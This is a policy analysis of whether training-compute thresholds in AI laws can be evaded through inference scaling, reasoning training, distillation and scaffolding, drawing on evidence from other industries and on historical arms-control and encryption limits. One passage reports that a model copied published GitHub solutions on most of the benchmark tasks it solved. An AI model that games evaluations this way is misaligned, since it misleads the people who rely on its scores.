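Extra inference compute improves a model's performance much more when the model has been trained to use it. In a 2025 article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on hard mathematics problems, while o1 set to high effort scored 77% and 95%. Epoch guessed that the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

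DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published a similar case. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training. Part of these gains comes from longer answers, so they reflect more inference compute as well as more training.

Current laws count reinforcement learning, but they weight every operation equally, wherever it occurs. A lab with 10^24 FLOP left under a threshold can therefore gain far more capability by using it to train reasoning than by using it for pre-training. It would make the same choice without a threshold, since training reasoning also yields more capability per dollar.

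### Training on amplified output

When a customer uses extra inference to improve a deployed model's answers, it adds to the cost of every question. A lab can make this a one-time cost by training a successor on the improved answers, so that the new model retains the improvement.

Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which began as an untrained network for guessing good moves. DeepMind amplified the network by having it search thousands of possible continuations before each move, and had two amplified copies play 25,000 games. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it could make many of them without searching, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network reached 3,055, which is professional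 strength.

A lab could put a language model through the same cycle: have it reason at length, keep the good answers, train a model to produce them directly, and start again. Mathematics and programming suit this best because a computer can check the results. Ord mentioned reports that OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the output of o1. But Go has a fixed board and a clear winner, and with language models the cycle might stall after a few rounds or need a larger model each time. In October 2025 Ord noted that no lab had visibly made this cycle work for language models, and took that as a reason for doubt.

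Ruiloba Portilla could test only whether conditions favour training on amplified output. Labs increasingly train smaller models on more data than would give the best performance for the training compute used. Relative to that optimum, model size has shrunk by a factor of about 0.58 a year. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so generating millions of long solutions costs less. This is weak evidence, because a lab that cared only about serving chatbot customers cheaply would also train smaller models. A comparison of two models trained with equal compute, one of them on amplified output, would be better evidence, but labs don't publish such comparisons.

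The trend towards small models has given labs another way to get under a threshold. A lab can train a larger model on less data, which saves training compute but uses more compute for every answer. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson thought labs could not save training compute this way, because labs were already training with as little compute as they could for a given performance. Labs have since moved to smaller models trained on more data, and they could move back. The formula that Villalobos and Atkinson used implies that a lab with a heavily overtrained model could cut training compute by up to 1.2 orders of magnitude by raising inference compute by 0.7. That is an exchange rate of about 0.6, better than any other in this section. The switch needs no new research, so a lab that used it to get under a threshold would change its product but not its research programme.

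### Scaffolding and teams of agents

Older studies expressed the benefit of scaffolding as a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The 2026 studies mostly report benchmark scores, and their findings differ on how much scaffolding matters.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which the scaffold, or "harness", changed but the model did not. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. By comparison, six leading models using the standard scaffold were within 4.9 points of one another. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line, an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7%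 to 77.0%. They argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models.

The largest gaps between scaffolds need careful interpretation. On one small software benchmark, o4-mini's score differed by nearly 48 points between a scaffold built for coding and a general-purpose one, which shows how badly an unsuitable scaffold can do rather than how much a good one adds. Effects were also large in *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% with a basic scaffold, 48.1% with Claude Code and 61.7% with a scaffold called Latch. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment by Starace, who fixed the design in advance and found differences of up to 28 points for the same model on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

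Other studies found that the choice of scaffold had little effect on performance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds on a repaired version of the software benchmark. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. It had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that, on this measure, those two commercial products did no better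 than METR's own scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the repaired tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The older version of the benchmark was also unreliable. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and report that one model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Some of the gains that Zhang and colleagues attribute to scaffolds may therefore come from internet access.

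Stronger models may also depend less on scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that GPT-4o's score on software tasks ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range that also includes any difference between the two models. But the pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since the 23-point gain in *SpatialBench* was for Opus 4.5. A partial explanation comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which found that changing the scaffold reorders models much more on some benchmarks than on others, and can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total.

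There is much less evidence on teams of agents. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, adding a second agent that only searches the code raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points. One of METR's scaffolds consults an adviser agent before each action. A team uses more inference than a single agent, so a fair test would give both the same number of tokens.

In the survey, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in one scaffold added 24 points on software tasks. Apart from the extreme cases, the scaffold changes that Zhang and colleagues list added about 7 to 16 points on similar benchmarks. By this rough comparison, better scaffolding can be worth a good part of a model upgrade to a lab with a poor scaffold, and almost nothing to a lab that already has a good one. A threshold gives labs little extra reason to improve their scaffolds, because a better scaffold is just as useful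 to a lab above the threshold as to one below it. Customers can also build their own scaffolds after release, when the developer's compute total has long been settled.

### Distillation and better algorithms

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference. It concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but is unlikely to reduce it tenfold.

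The savings look larger on narrow tests. DeepSeek trained several small models on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which guessing earns about 25%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% on the mathematics problems but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. A small model can apparently learn to solve one kind of problem well without acquiring the rest of its teacher's abilities.

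Broader comparisons are rarer. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. Distilling R1 took only about four billion tokens, whereas large models train on trillions. But distillation needs a teacher model, and companies can keep their best models private. Epoch also expects that a lab would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many settings.

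Distillation requires a teacher model that someone has already trained. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A lab that distils its own model has already done the large training run, and if it released that model, it already has the duties that come with it. Distillation is more useful to a company that uses someone else's model as the teacher.

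Algorithmic progress needs no teacher model and doesn't increase the compute used to answer a question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites estimates that it cuts the compute needed for a given performance two- to sixfold each year. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes about 15 to 40 months. These averages may overstate the savings for smaller training runs, since Epoch notes that some advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more at larger scale.

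Ideas also spread between labs, and several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. If both figures are right, Europe's threshold falls between two models that performed similarly on some benchmarks. DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI, so it had a strong reason to use less regardless of the law.

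### Loopholes and how much they save

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quantified the four techniques Ansari later listed for staying under a threshold. They estimated that reusing a model, for instance by distilling it, cuts training compute by up to a factor of ten, and that expanding a model by adding new parameters to trained ones cuts it by 20% to 76%. For fine-tuning, they estimated that a detectable improvement in general ability requires adding at least about 15% to the original training compute.

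The tenfold figure comes from favourable cases. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They also doubt that heavy inference would appeal to many developers, because it makes every answer more expensive.

*The Inference Gap*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, divides the wider problem into three gaps. First, developers can train a model below the compute threshold and use heavy inference to reach "frontier-level capabilities". Second, tests before release use a fixed amount of inference and can miss what a model does with more. Third, the reasoning that produces an answer may be hidden, or may not reflect how the model reached it. The measurements support the claim about testing better than the claim about thresholds. Results from OpenAI's o1 and gpt-oss models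 show that a model's score depends heavily on how long it reasons. But a small model with heavy inference generally reaches only what larger models do with less. Europe's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference when they assess risk, but only for models that are covered by the rules because they meet the training threshold or have been designated.

A lab can combine several of these methods, but the savings don't simply add up. Because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other, Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of inference techniques to save at most two to three orders of magnitude of training compute, except where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* likewise describes the tradeoff between training and inference as working only within a limited range.

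| Input | Measured or estimated gain | Limits | Do current laws count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning after release | One order of magnitude of training for 1 to 2 of inference (Epoch AI); about 1.2 in tokens on GPQA Diamond (Ruiloba Portilla) | Levels off; seems weaker on hard tasks; costs more for every answer | No |
| Many attempts with automatic checking | 3 to 4 orders of training for 5 to 6 of inference | Only where checking is cheap; partly extrapolated | No |
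| Training in reasoning | GPT-4o to o1: 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond for perhaps 10% more training compute | Needs a strong base model; includes the effect of longer answers | Yes, at the same weight as pre-training |
| Training on amplified output | Large in Go; no public measurement for language models | May stall; easiest where answers can be checked | EU counts generating private data; state definitions name only training and later modification |
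| Larger model, less data | Up to 1.2 orders of training for 0.7 of inference | Only for overtrained models; slower and dearer to run | Training yes, extra inference no |
| Scaffolding | From under 1 point to about 16 in most software tests; up to 28 elsewhere | Small if the existing scaffold is good; helps covered models too | No |
| Additional agents | About 2 points from one search agent | Very little evidence; uses more inference | No |
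| Distillation | Several-fold, probably less than tenfold | Needs a stronger teacher; loses breadth as models shrink | Student's training yes; teacher's training need not count in the EU |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Needs an existing model | Largely, where the total includes the original training |
| Better algorithms | Two- to sixfold a year | May save less in smaller runs | No, unless regulators lower the threshold or, in the EU, designate the model |

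## Statistical studies of thresholds in other industries

Substitutes for training compute exist, but that doesn't show that a rule would make labs look for more of them. Other industries provide better evidence, because economists can compare hundreds of firms or products on either side of a threshold, or the same ones before and after a government moved it. Companies clearly redesign products to suit a threshold. Fewer studies show companies changing what they research, and these cover French labour law, American power plants and cancer drugs.

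### Fifty employees in France

Until 2018, a French company took on many duties when it reached 50 employees, as Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen explain in *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (2021). It needed a works council, a minimum training budget and, before any collective dismissal, a plan formed with the labour ministry.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of the duties that apply at 50 employees. Without the law, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. In France, firms instead cluster just below 50 employees, and their number then drops abruptly. The more firms stay small to avoid the duties, the costlier the duties must be, and they estimated a burden equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

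The pile-up is easy to see, but the estimated loss to the country depends on the model. An earlier version of the paper by Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss at below 1% of GDP if wages can fall and above 5% if they can't. The later estimates range from 1.3% to 3.4%.

Some of the pile-up may reflect misreported headcounts. The spike at 49 employees is clear in tax records but fainter in social security declarations, and the economists Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu argue that this is because the declarations are harder to manipulate. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), reply that errors in the declared hours could blur a real spike. They add that unions and officials check headcounts, that fines are significant, and that the drop at 50 appears in both sources.

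They mainly asked whether the 50-employee threshold changed what firms invented. They matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 firms that started with 10 to 100 employees, and followed them from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rises with size in almost a straight line until just below 50 employees, where it dips. Above 50, it rises again, but more slowly.

Firms with 48 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the law, so Aghion and colleagues also ran a test closer to an experiment. If Brazil starts importing more pumps from the rest of the world, a French firm that already sells pumps there has a new reason to innovate, whatever its headcount. Across 20,640 manufacturers that exported, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. The response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees, even after the researchers allowed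 for each firm's own trend in patenting. Garcia-Vega, Kneller and Stiebale found consistent evidence in Spain, where innovation rose after a reform relaxed a similar size-based rule.

Aghion and colleagues found the drop among minor patents, the 90% that later inventors cited least, and no measurable drop among the top 10%. The result was similar when they instead ranked patents by how much their wording differed from that of earlier patents in the same field. They explain that a small invention might take a firm from 49 employees to 51, which brings all the duties for little extra business, whereas a major one takes it far enough past the threshold for the extra business to justify the duties. Highly cited patents are rare, however, so the data could miss a modest effect on them.

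Griffith and Macartney compared countries and found the opposite: stricter job protection reduced radical inventions but not incremental ones. This may be because a firm can grow past a 50-employee threshold, while a law that makes every dismissal expensive still applies as the firm grows, and risky projects are the most likely to end in dismissals.

The most relevant result for AI concerns automation. The French law counts workers but not the machines that replace them, roughly as a training threshold doesn't count inference. Garicano and colleagues report that firms near the line bought more equipment, outsourced more and hired more skilled staff. Aghion and colleagues then used software to sort patents by whether their text described automation. When demand rose, firms just below the line became less likely to file patents that had little to do with automation and more likely to file automation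 patents. This is redirected research in the sense used here, although the result comes from a secondary test that depends on how the software classified the patents.

Aghion and colleagues also estimated that the law lowered innovation across the French economy by 5.7%. This estimate is much less certain than the dip below 50. It relies on patenting rising more slowly with firm size above the line (a slope of 1.71) than below it (1.80). The difference of 0.09 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily be chance. The middle half of their simulations give losses from 1.0% to 10.5%. In their favour, they found no such flattening in British or American data, and two different methods gave similar losses for exporting manufacturers, of 14% to 15%.

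### Cars that gained weight

Japan requires each carmaker's fleet to reach an average fuel economy, with targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard in force until 2008, a car weighing just under 1,520 kilograms had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and one weighing 1,520 had a target of 10.5. A carmaker could therefore make compliance easier by adding a few kilograms to a car just below a step.

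Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured how often carmakers did this, using every model on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They used a method called bunching analysis, which estimates how many products would have been at a threshold if the threshold had no effect:

1. Sort the models into narrow bins, here 10 kilograms wide, and count each bin.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins at the thresholds.
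3. Subtract the curve from the actual count at each threshold. The difference is the excess.
4. Raise the curve below the threshold until the totals match, because the extra cars must have come from somewhere.

At 1,520 kilograms the curve predicts about 104 entries for the years to 2008, but the actual count was about 389. At 2,020 kilograms the actual count was 8.5 times the prediction. Overall, Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms.

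The government redrew the steps in 2009, and the spikes moved to the new thresholds. A general taste for heavier cars can't explain that shift, which makes this the most convincing evidence of threshold gaming in these studies. In the journal version, Ito and Sallee (2018) also conclude that the rule increased weight. The cars physically became heavier, which worked against the purpose of the law because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation in the earlier version, the added weight leads to 103 more deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

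The evidence that cars got heavier is stronger than the estimate of how much. Step 4 assumes that each car came from the weight class immediately below, so the method would understate the increase for any car that moved up more than one class. Ito and Sallee also count models rather than sales. Bunching analysis only measures where finished products fall relative to the thresholds, so it can't show whether Japanese engineers researched different things as a result.

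Thresholds don't always produce bunching. Ito and Sallee cite research showing that American livestock farms stayed small to avoid federal rules. But Becker and Henderson found no sign that firms shrank to qualify for the Clean Air Act's exemption for small firms in polluted counties. Instead, firms opened in cleaner counties.

European carmakers could also improve a car's test result by more than they reduced its emissions on the road. The European Union set a standard, introduced in 2015, that aimed to cut carbon dioxide from cars by 18%, according to a research brief by Reynaert. The full study, *Abatement strategies and the cost of environmental regulation* (Reynaert, 2021), followed the market from 1998 to 2011 and found that manufacturers lowered their official emission ratings by 14%. They did so by adopting new technology and gaming the tests, not by making smaller cars or selling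 a different mix.

Since gaming accounts for part of the 14%, real emissions fell by less. The standard missed its target and, by Reynaert's estimate, did not leave society better off. Reynaert calculates that tests closer to real driving would have made the policy worthwhile, because much larger savings in emissions would have outweighed the costlier technology and further rise in car prices. A weak test therefore reduces the incentive to develop better technology, because a company that can improve its score cheaply has less need to improve the product.

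### Two ways of regulating sulphur

American law on power plants comes closest to showing a rule steering research, because Congress changed the type of rule but kept the pollutant the same. From 1977, most new coal plants had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, a requirement meant partly to protect the jobs of miners in states with high-sulphur coal. The scrubbers had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide, or 70% at plants with low emissions, and a plant gained nothing under this rule by removing more.

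In 1990 Congress replaced the equipment requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted and could sell any they didn't use, so every extra ton they removed was now worth money.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, tested whether inventors noticed. The study compares 180 scrubbers with the stock of relevant patents at the time each one was installed. A patent granted s years earlier counts towards the stock with this weight:

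e^(−0.1s) × (1 − e^(−0.25(s+1)))

The first part shrinks as inventions become obsolete, and the second grows as they spread. Together they make a patent most influential four years after it is granted.

| | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in a scrubber's yearly running costs, per patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |
| Gain in sulphur removed, per patent | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |

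The savings are small compared with average running costs of about $3 million a year, but they come from a single patent, and dozens were granted each year. Together, a typical year's patents raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points in the 1990s, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 under the old rule.

The scrubbers changed in the same way. Under the 1977 requirement, 44% of them removed exactly 90% of the sulphur and only 17% removed more. In the 1990s, 73% of scrubbers removed at least 95%.

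Permits did not increase patenting on sulphur control, which was higher before 1990 than after, so anyone who only counted patents would have concluded that permits had discouraged innovation or done nothing. Popp had to link patents to the performance of actual equipment to see that inventors had changed their goal. To test whether the older patents could also have improved removal but plants had no reason to use them until the 1990s, Popp assumed that patents took 17 years to have their full effect. The older patents still made almost no difference.

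Popp still compares one period with another, with no group of plants that kept the old rule. His measure of 1990s patents is zero before 1990 and then grows, so it could pick up anything else that improved scrubbers during the decade. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants whose controls removed at least 90% of the sulphur. Cheaper rail transport made low-sulphur coal affordable, so many plants no longer needed scrubbers, and those that still bought them may have been the plants whose operators wanted the best ones. Only 26 scrubbers in the sample date from the 1990s. The finding that patents under the old rule did not improve sulphur removal is more reliable than the estimated size of the later gain.

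Hounshell and co-authors studied patents from Japan, Germany and the United States for controls on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. They found that innovation began only once each government had strict rules. Popp found that inventors responded to rules in their own country and not to foreign ones, although American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. Countries acted at different times, so a worldwide trend is less likely to explain this innovation than the innovation in sulphur controls. The distinction between domestic and foreign rules matters less for AI, because an American lab that sells its models in Europe has to follow the European law.

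### Results that take too long

Drug research has no threshold of this kind, but a requirement for evidence can also steer research if some evidence takes longer to collect. To show that a cancer drug extends life, a company has to wait until enough patients have died, and its patent is running out in the meantime. The wait is much longer for early-stage cancer than for late-stage cancer, and longer still for prevention.

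Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, found that private research is skewed away from drugs for groups of patients whose treatments take longer to reach the market, and that many years of life appear to be lost as a result. Drugs for late-stage cancer are also cheaper to develop, partly because their trials end sooner, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*. Early and late cancers differ in other ways, including how hard they are to treat, so trial length doesn't explain all of the difference in investment.

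Budish and colleagues examine three remedies: research subsidies, changes to patents, and surrogate endpoints, which are earlier measurements that stand in for survival. If regulators accept a surrogate, a company can finish the trial sooner and sell the drug for longer under patent, which makes slow-moving cancers more attractive to study. But a surrogate is itself a proxy, and if it predicts survival poorly, companies will have reason to develop drugs that improve the measurement and do little for patients.

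### From thousands of firms to a few labs

| Rule | Relabelling | Redesign | Redirected research |
|---|---|---|---|
| France's 50-employee line | Possible; records disagree | Firms stay small, buy machinery and outsource | Fewer minor patents just below the line, more on automation |
| Japan's fuel targets by weight | No evidence; the added weight was real | About 10% of models became heavier | Not measured |
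| Europe's car emission standard | Gaming of tests | New technology, without smaller cars | Adoption measured, not research |
| American sulphur rules | Not measured | Scrubbers at 90%, then mostly 95% or more | From cheaper scrubbers to cheaper and more effective ones |
| Evidence for cancer drugs | Not measured | Not measured | Towards patients whose results come sooner |

Carmakers placed their models within 10 kilograms of a weight step. If AI labs bunch just under compute thresholds, it will be very hard to prove. Ten kilograms is less than 1% of a 1,520-kilogram car, whereas the European Commission's tolerance for compute estimates is 30%, and outsiders' estimates for closed models can be off by more. Ito and Sallee also had between 1,100 and 1,700 car models a year to count.

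Suppose a smooth trend predicts one AI model in a narrow band below 10^26 FLOP, and four appear. Chance would produce four or more about 2% of the time, which is suggestive. But a 30% error in the compute estimates for two of those models could remove the pattern. Internal records showing why a lab ended a training run would be better evidence.

Most of the 5.7% loss that Aghion and colleagues estimate wouldn't carry over to AI, even if the number were exact. Their model treats the French duties as a tax that grows with a firm's profits, so the tax discourages innovation in large firms too, whereas the duties in AI laws barely grow above the threshold. The dip in innovation among firms just below 50 employees is a better comparison, and it suggests that a similar effect in AI would appear in smaller labs approaching a threshold. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years without losing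 its customers, but a leading AI lab that held its training compute constant for years would probably fall behind. A leading lab that plans a tenfold larger run resembles a French firm with a major invention, which crosses the threshold anyway.

The automation patents are still the best reason to expect some redirection. French firms close to the threshold did more research on replacing workers, the input that the law counts, even though the duties equalled only a few percent of their labour costs. Labs close to a compute threshold could likewise put more work into reasoning or distillation. But Aghion and colleagues could compare the French firms with others further from the threshold because the firms differed mainly in size. There are too few AI labs for a similar comparison, and nearly all of them already work on reasoning.

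The speed of AI research makes the problem worse. A lab can change direction in months, so any response to a law should appear sooner than it did among scrubber makers, but everything else in AI changes just as fast. Algorithms are improving so quickly that nobody could detect a shift of 5% or 10% by comparing the years before and after a law. Patents won't help much either, since labs can keep methods secret. Like a count of scrubber patents, a count of published papers on reasoning would measure how much work labs published, but not what the law had led them to try to achieve.

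The scrubber study has a clearer implication for safety research. The American state laws mostly prescribe documents and audits. If labs respond as inventors did before 1990, they will look for cheaper ways to produce these, and will have little reason to make audits better at finding dangerous behaviour than the law requires. A performance rule would reward each further reduction in risk. Sulphur permits could do this because officials can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney. Officials have no comparable way to measure the risk from an AI model, and if a law rewarded labs for their scores on an unreliable test, labs could respond as European carmakers did.

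## Historical cases: warships, missiles, encryption and supercomputers

There are as few great powers as frontier AI labs, but their archives and professional journals sometimes record why engineers chose one design over another. In each of the following cases, governments set a numerical limit on a technical measure and engineers worked around it. It is harder to tell how much of that work they would have done without the limit.

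### Cruisers at 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped a race between Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy to build battleships. It limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of warship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but didn't limit how many cruisers a navy could build. The tonnage covered a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition, but not its fuel.

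Navies immediately built cruisers up to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. The U.S. Naval Institute's *What Naval Building Program Means Design* (1928) explained that cruisers of this size would serve the American navy best, so the designer had to fit the best possible ship within the limit. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) described a type that no navy could do without, although European navies' experience of war gave them no reason to want it. A newspaper report of the same year, *Royal Navy Cruisers*, dismissed the ships as "a hybrid type born of political expediency". Another, *Smaller Cruisers*, noted in 1936 that the British Admiralty had always thought 10,000 tons excessive.

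Navies had come to treat the cap as a target, because a navy that built smaller cruisers risked meeting larger ones. Kleven and Waseem's taxpayers lower their incomes to reach a notch, but cruisers also grew to reach the cap. They might have grown without the treaty, though. Britain's Hawkins class, designed during the First World War, already came close to 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and before the war Britain had built cruisers of up to 14,600 tons. The treaty probably determined the size at which cruisers settled rather than whether they grew.

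The tonnage limit had a clearer effect on what designers worked on, because every ton they saved on the hull could go into guns, armour or engines. The obvious way to save weight was welding, which joins steel plates by melting them together and so avoids rivets and overlapping edges. Germany, under a similar limit in the Treaty of Versailles, used it extensively. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Special Characteristics Ersatz Preussen* (1929) estimated that welding could save 800 tons in a 10,000-ton vessel. Germany's designers also accepted half the engine power of other navies' cruisers, which saved another 1,000 tons, and fitted 11-inch guns.

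The American navy paid builders bonuses for saving weight, and they used more welding and aluminium than ever before. The first eight American treaty cruisers were about 1,000 tons under the limit because designers, afraid of exceeding it, had left a wide margin. Italy's Zara class exceeded the limit, at more than 11,000 tons. If AI labs are similarly unsure of their compute totals, cautious ones may stop well short of a threshold, which would make any bunching below it harder to detect.

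*Welded British Warships*, a newspaper report from the late 1930s, attributes welding's "great advance" to the need to save weight in warships under treaty limits. The dates don't fit this explanation very well. A British yard launched an all-welded merchant ship, the *Fullagar*, in 1920, before the first treaty. *Early Welding for the Royal Navy* finds little welding in any country's warships during the 1920s, when the pressure to save weight was already strong, and none in Britain's. The Royal Navy used stronger steel instead.

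Welding also had commercial appeal. A German naval officer reported in the 1930s that it cut the cost of ships by about 3% and their weight by up to 12%. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding Versus Riveting New Construction* (1937) doubted that welded ships were cheaper overall and proposed building two sister ships, one welded and one riveted, to find out. The article also shows why hull weight mattered under the treaty. To keep a ship's fighting qualities the same, a designer had to add two to four more tons of displacement for each extra ton of hull, and a treaty cruiser had none to spare. The limits probably brought welding into warships some years early, but shipbuilders would have adopted it eventually.

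The system of naval limits collapsed in the late 1930s, when Japan walked out of the last conference and the remaining powers gave up their limits on total tonnage (Naval Gazing, 2019). Shipyards continued to use welding afterward.

### Several warheads on one missile

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement, one of the two resulting accords, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). A launcher meant a silo on land or a launch tube on a submarine. The Soviet Union could keep 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, according to an official history by the OSD Historical Office.

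The SALT I agreement used missile launchers as a proxy for destructive power. Satellite images could show how many silos a country had but not how many warheads each missile carried. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement left warheads and bombers unlimited. Article IV, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), let both sides modernise and replace their missiles.

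The United States was already doing so by fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The new Minuteman III carried three warheads, so replacing a single-warhead missile with one tripled the warheads in that silo. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman IIIs.

The United States developed MIRVs before the freeze, so they aren't a clear example of a rule pushing engineers towards whatever it doesn't count. It tested them before the talks opened in late 1969, according to *SALT Treaties*, and put the first Minuteman IIIs into service in 1970. It wanted them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. It had added no long-range missiles since 1967 (Russian Life, 2007). *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which sets out the American government's case for the agreement, says that in the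 negotiations "we had no ongoing program but MIRV". The government had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile wasn't due until the 1980s, so the freeze didn't stop it from building anything it intended to build.

*SALT Treaties* attributes the lack of any limit on MIRVs to the American lead in developing them, so in this case the technology shaped the rule. A lab that lobbies over the wording of an AI law has a similar interest in keeping the methods it already does best outside the law's limits. Anyone who later compared the law with the lab's research could wrongly conclude that the law had steered the lab toward those methods.

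The freeze may have mattered more to the Soviet Union, which had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year and had to stop. It tested MIRVs in 1973 and was deploying them by 1975. But it had been working on simpler multiple warheads before the agreement, and it had reason to match American MIRVs, so the freeze can at most have sped up its move to MIRVs.

The other SALT I accord, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, strictly limited missile defences and so removed much of the original reason for MIRVs, but both countries kept deploying MIRVs. A research programme that has produced something useful may continue even after its original justification is gone.

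Correcting the proxy took nearly two decades. The negotiations for a second agreement ran through three presidencies, according to the Office of the Historian. The resulting treaty of 1979 limited missiles with MIRVs, but the United States never ratified it. The two countries did not sign a treaty that counted warheads until 1991.

### Forty-bit keys

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

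American law long treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1992 the software industry and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, agreed that products using either of two approved ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits would get quick export approval. Anything stronger needed its own licence.

Companies responded by making two versions of their products. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Lotus found a cleverer compromise for Notes. The international edition used 64-bit keys but included 24 of the bits in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to guess only 40 bits while everyone else had to guess all 64.

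Nobody would have built either product without the rule, because no customer wanted a deliberately weakened browser and maintaining two versions cost money. The rival explanation that the technology was coming anyway therefore fails in this case. But the rule mostly changed products, and cryptographers didn't start devoting their research to short keys.

Some of the work did move abroad. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free implementation of Netscape's encryption protocol. American export law didn't apply to his code, which grew into OpenSSL and was later used by much of the internet. RSA Data Security, an American company, opened an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to sell strong encryption from there. That same year, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The count doesn't show how many existed because of the American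 rule, since the internet was creating demand everywhere and cryptographers had published the main methods. RSA's move is better evidence of the rule's effect, because an American company had little other reason to base that business in Australia.

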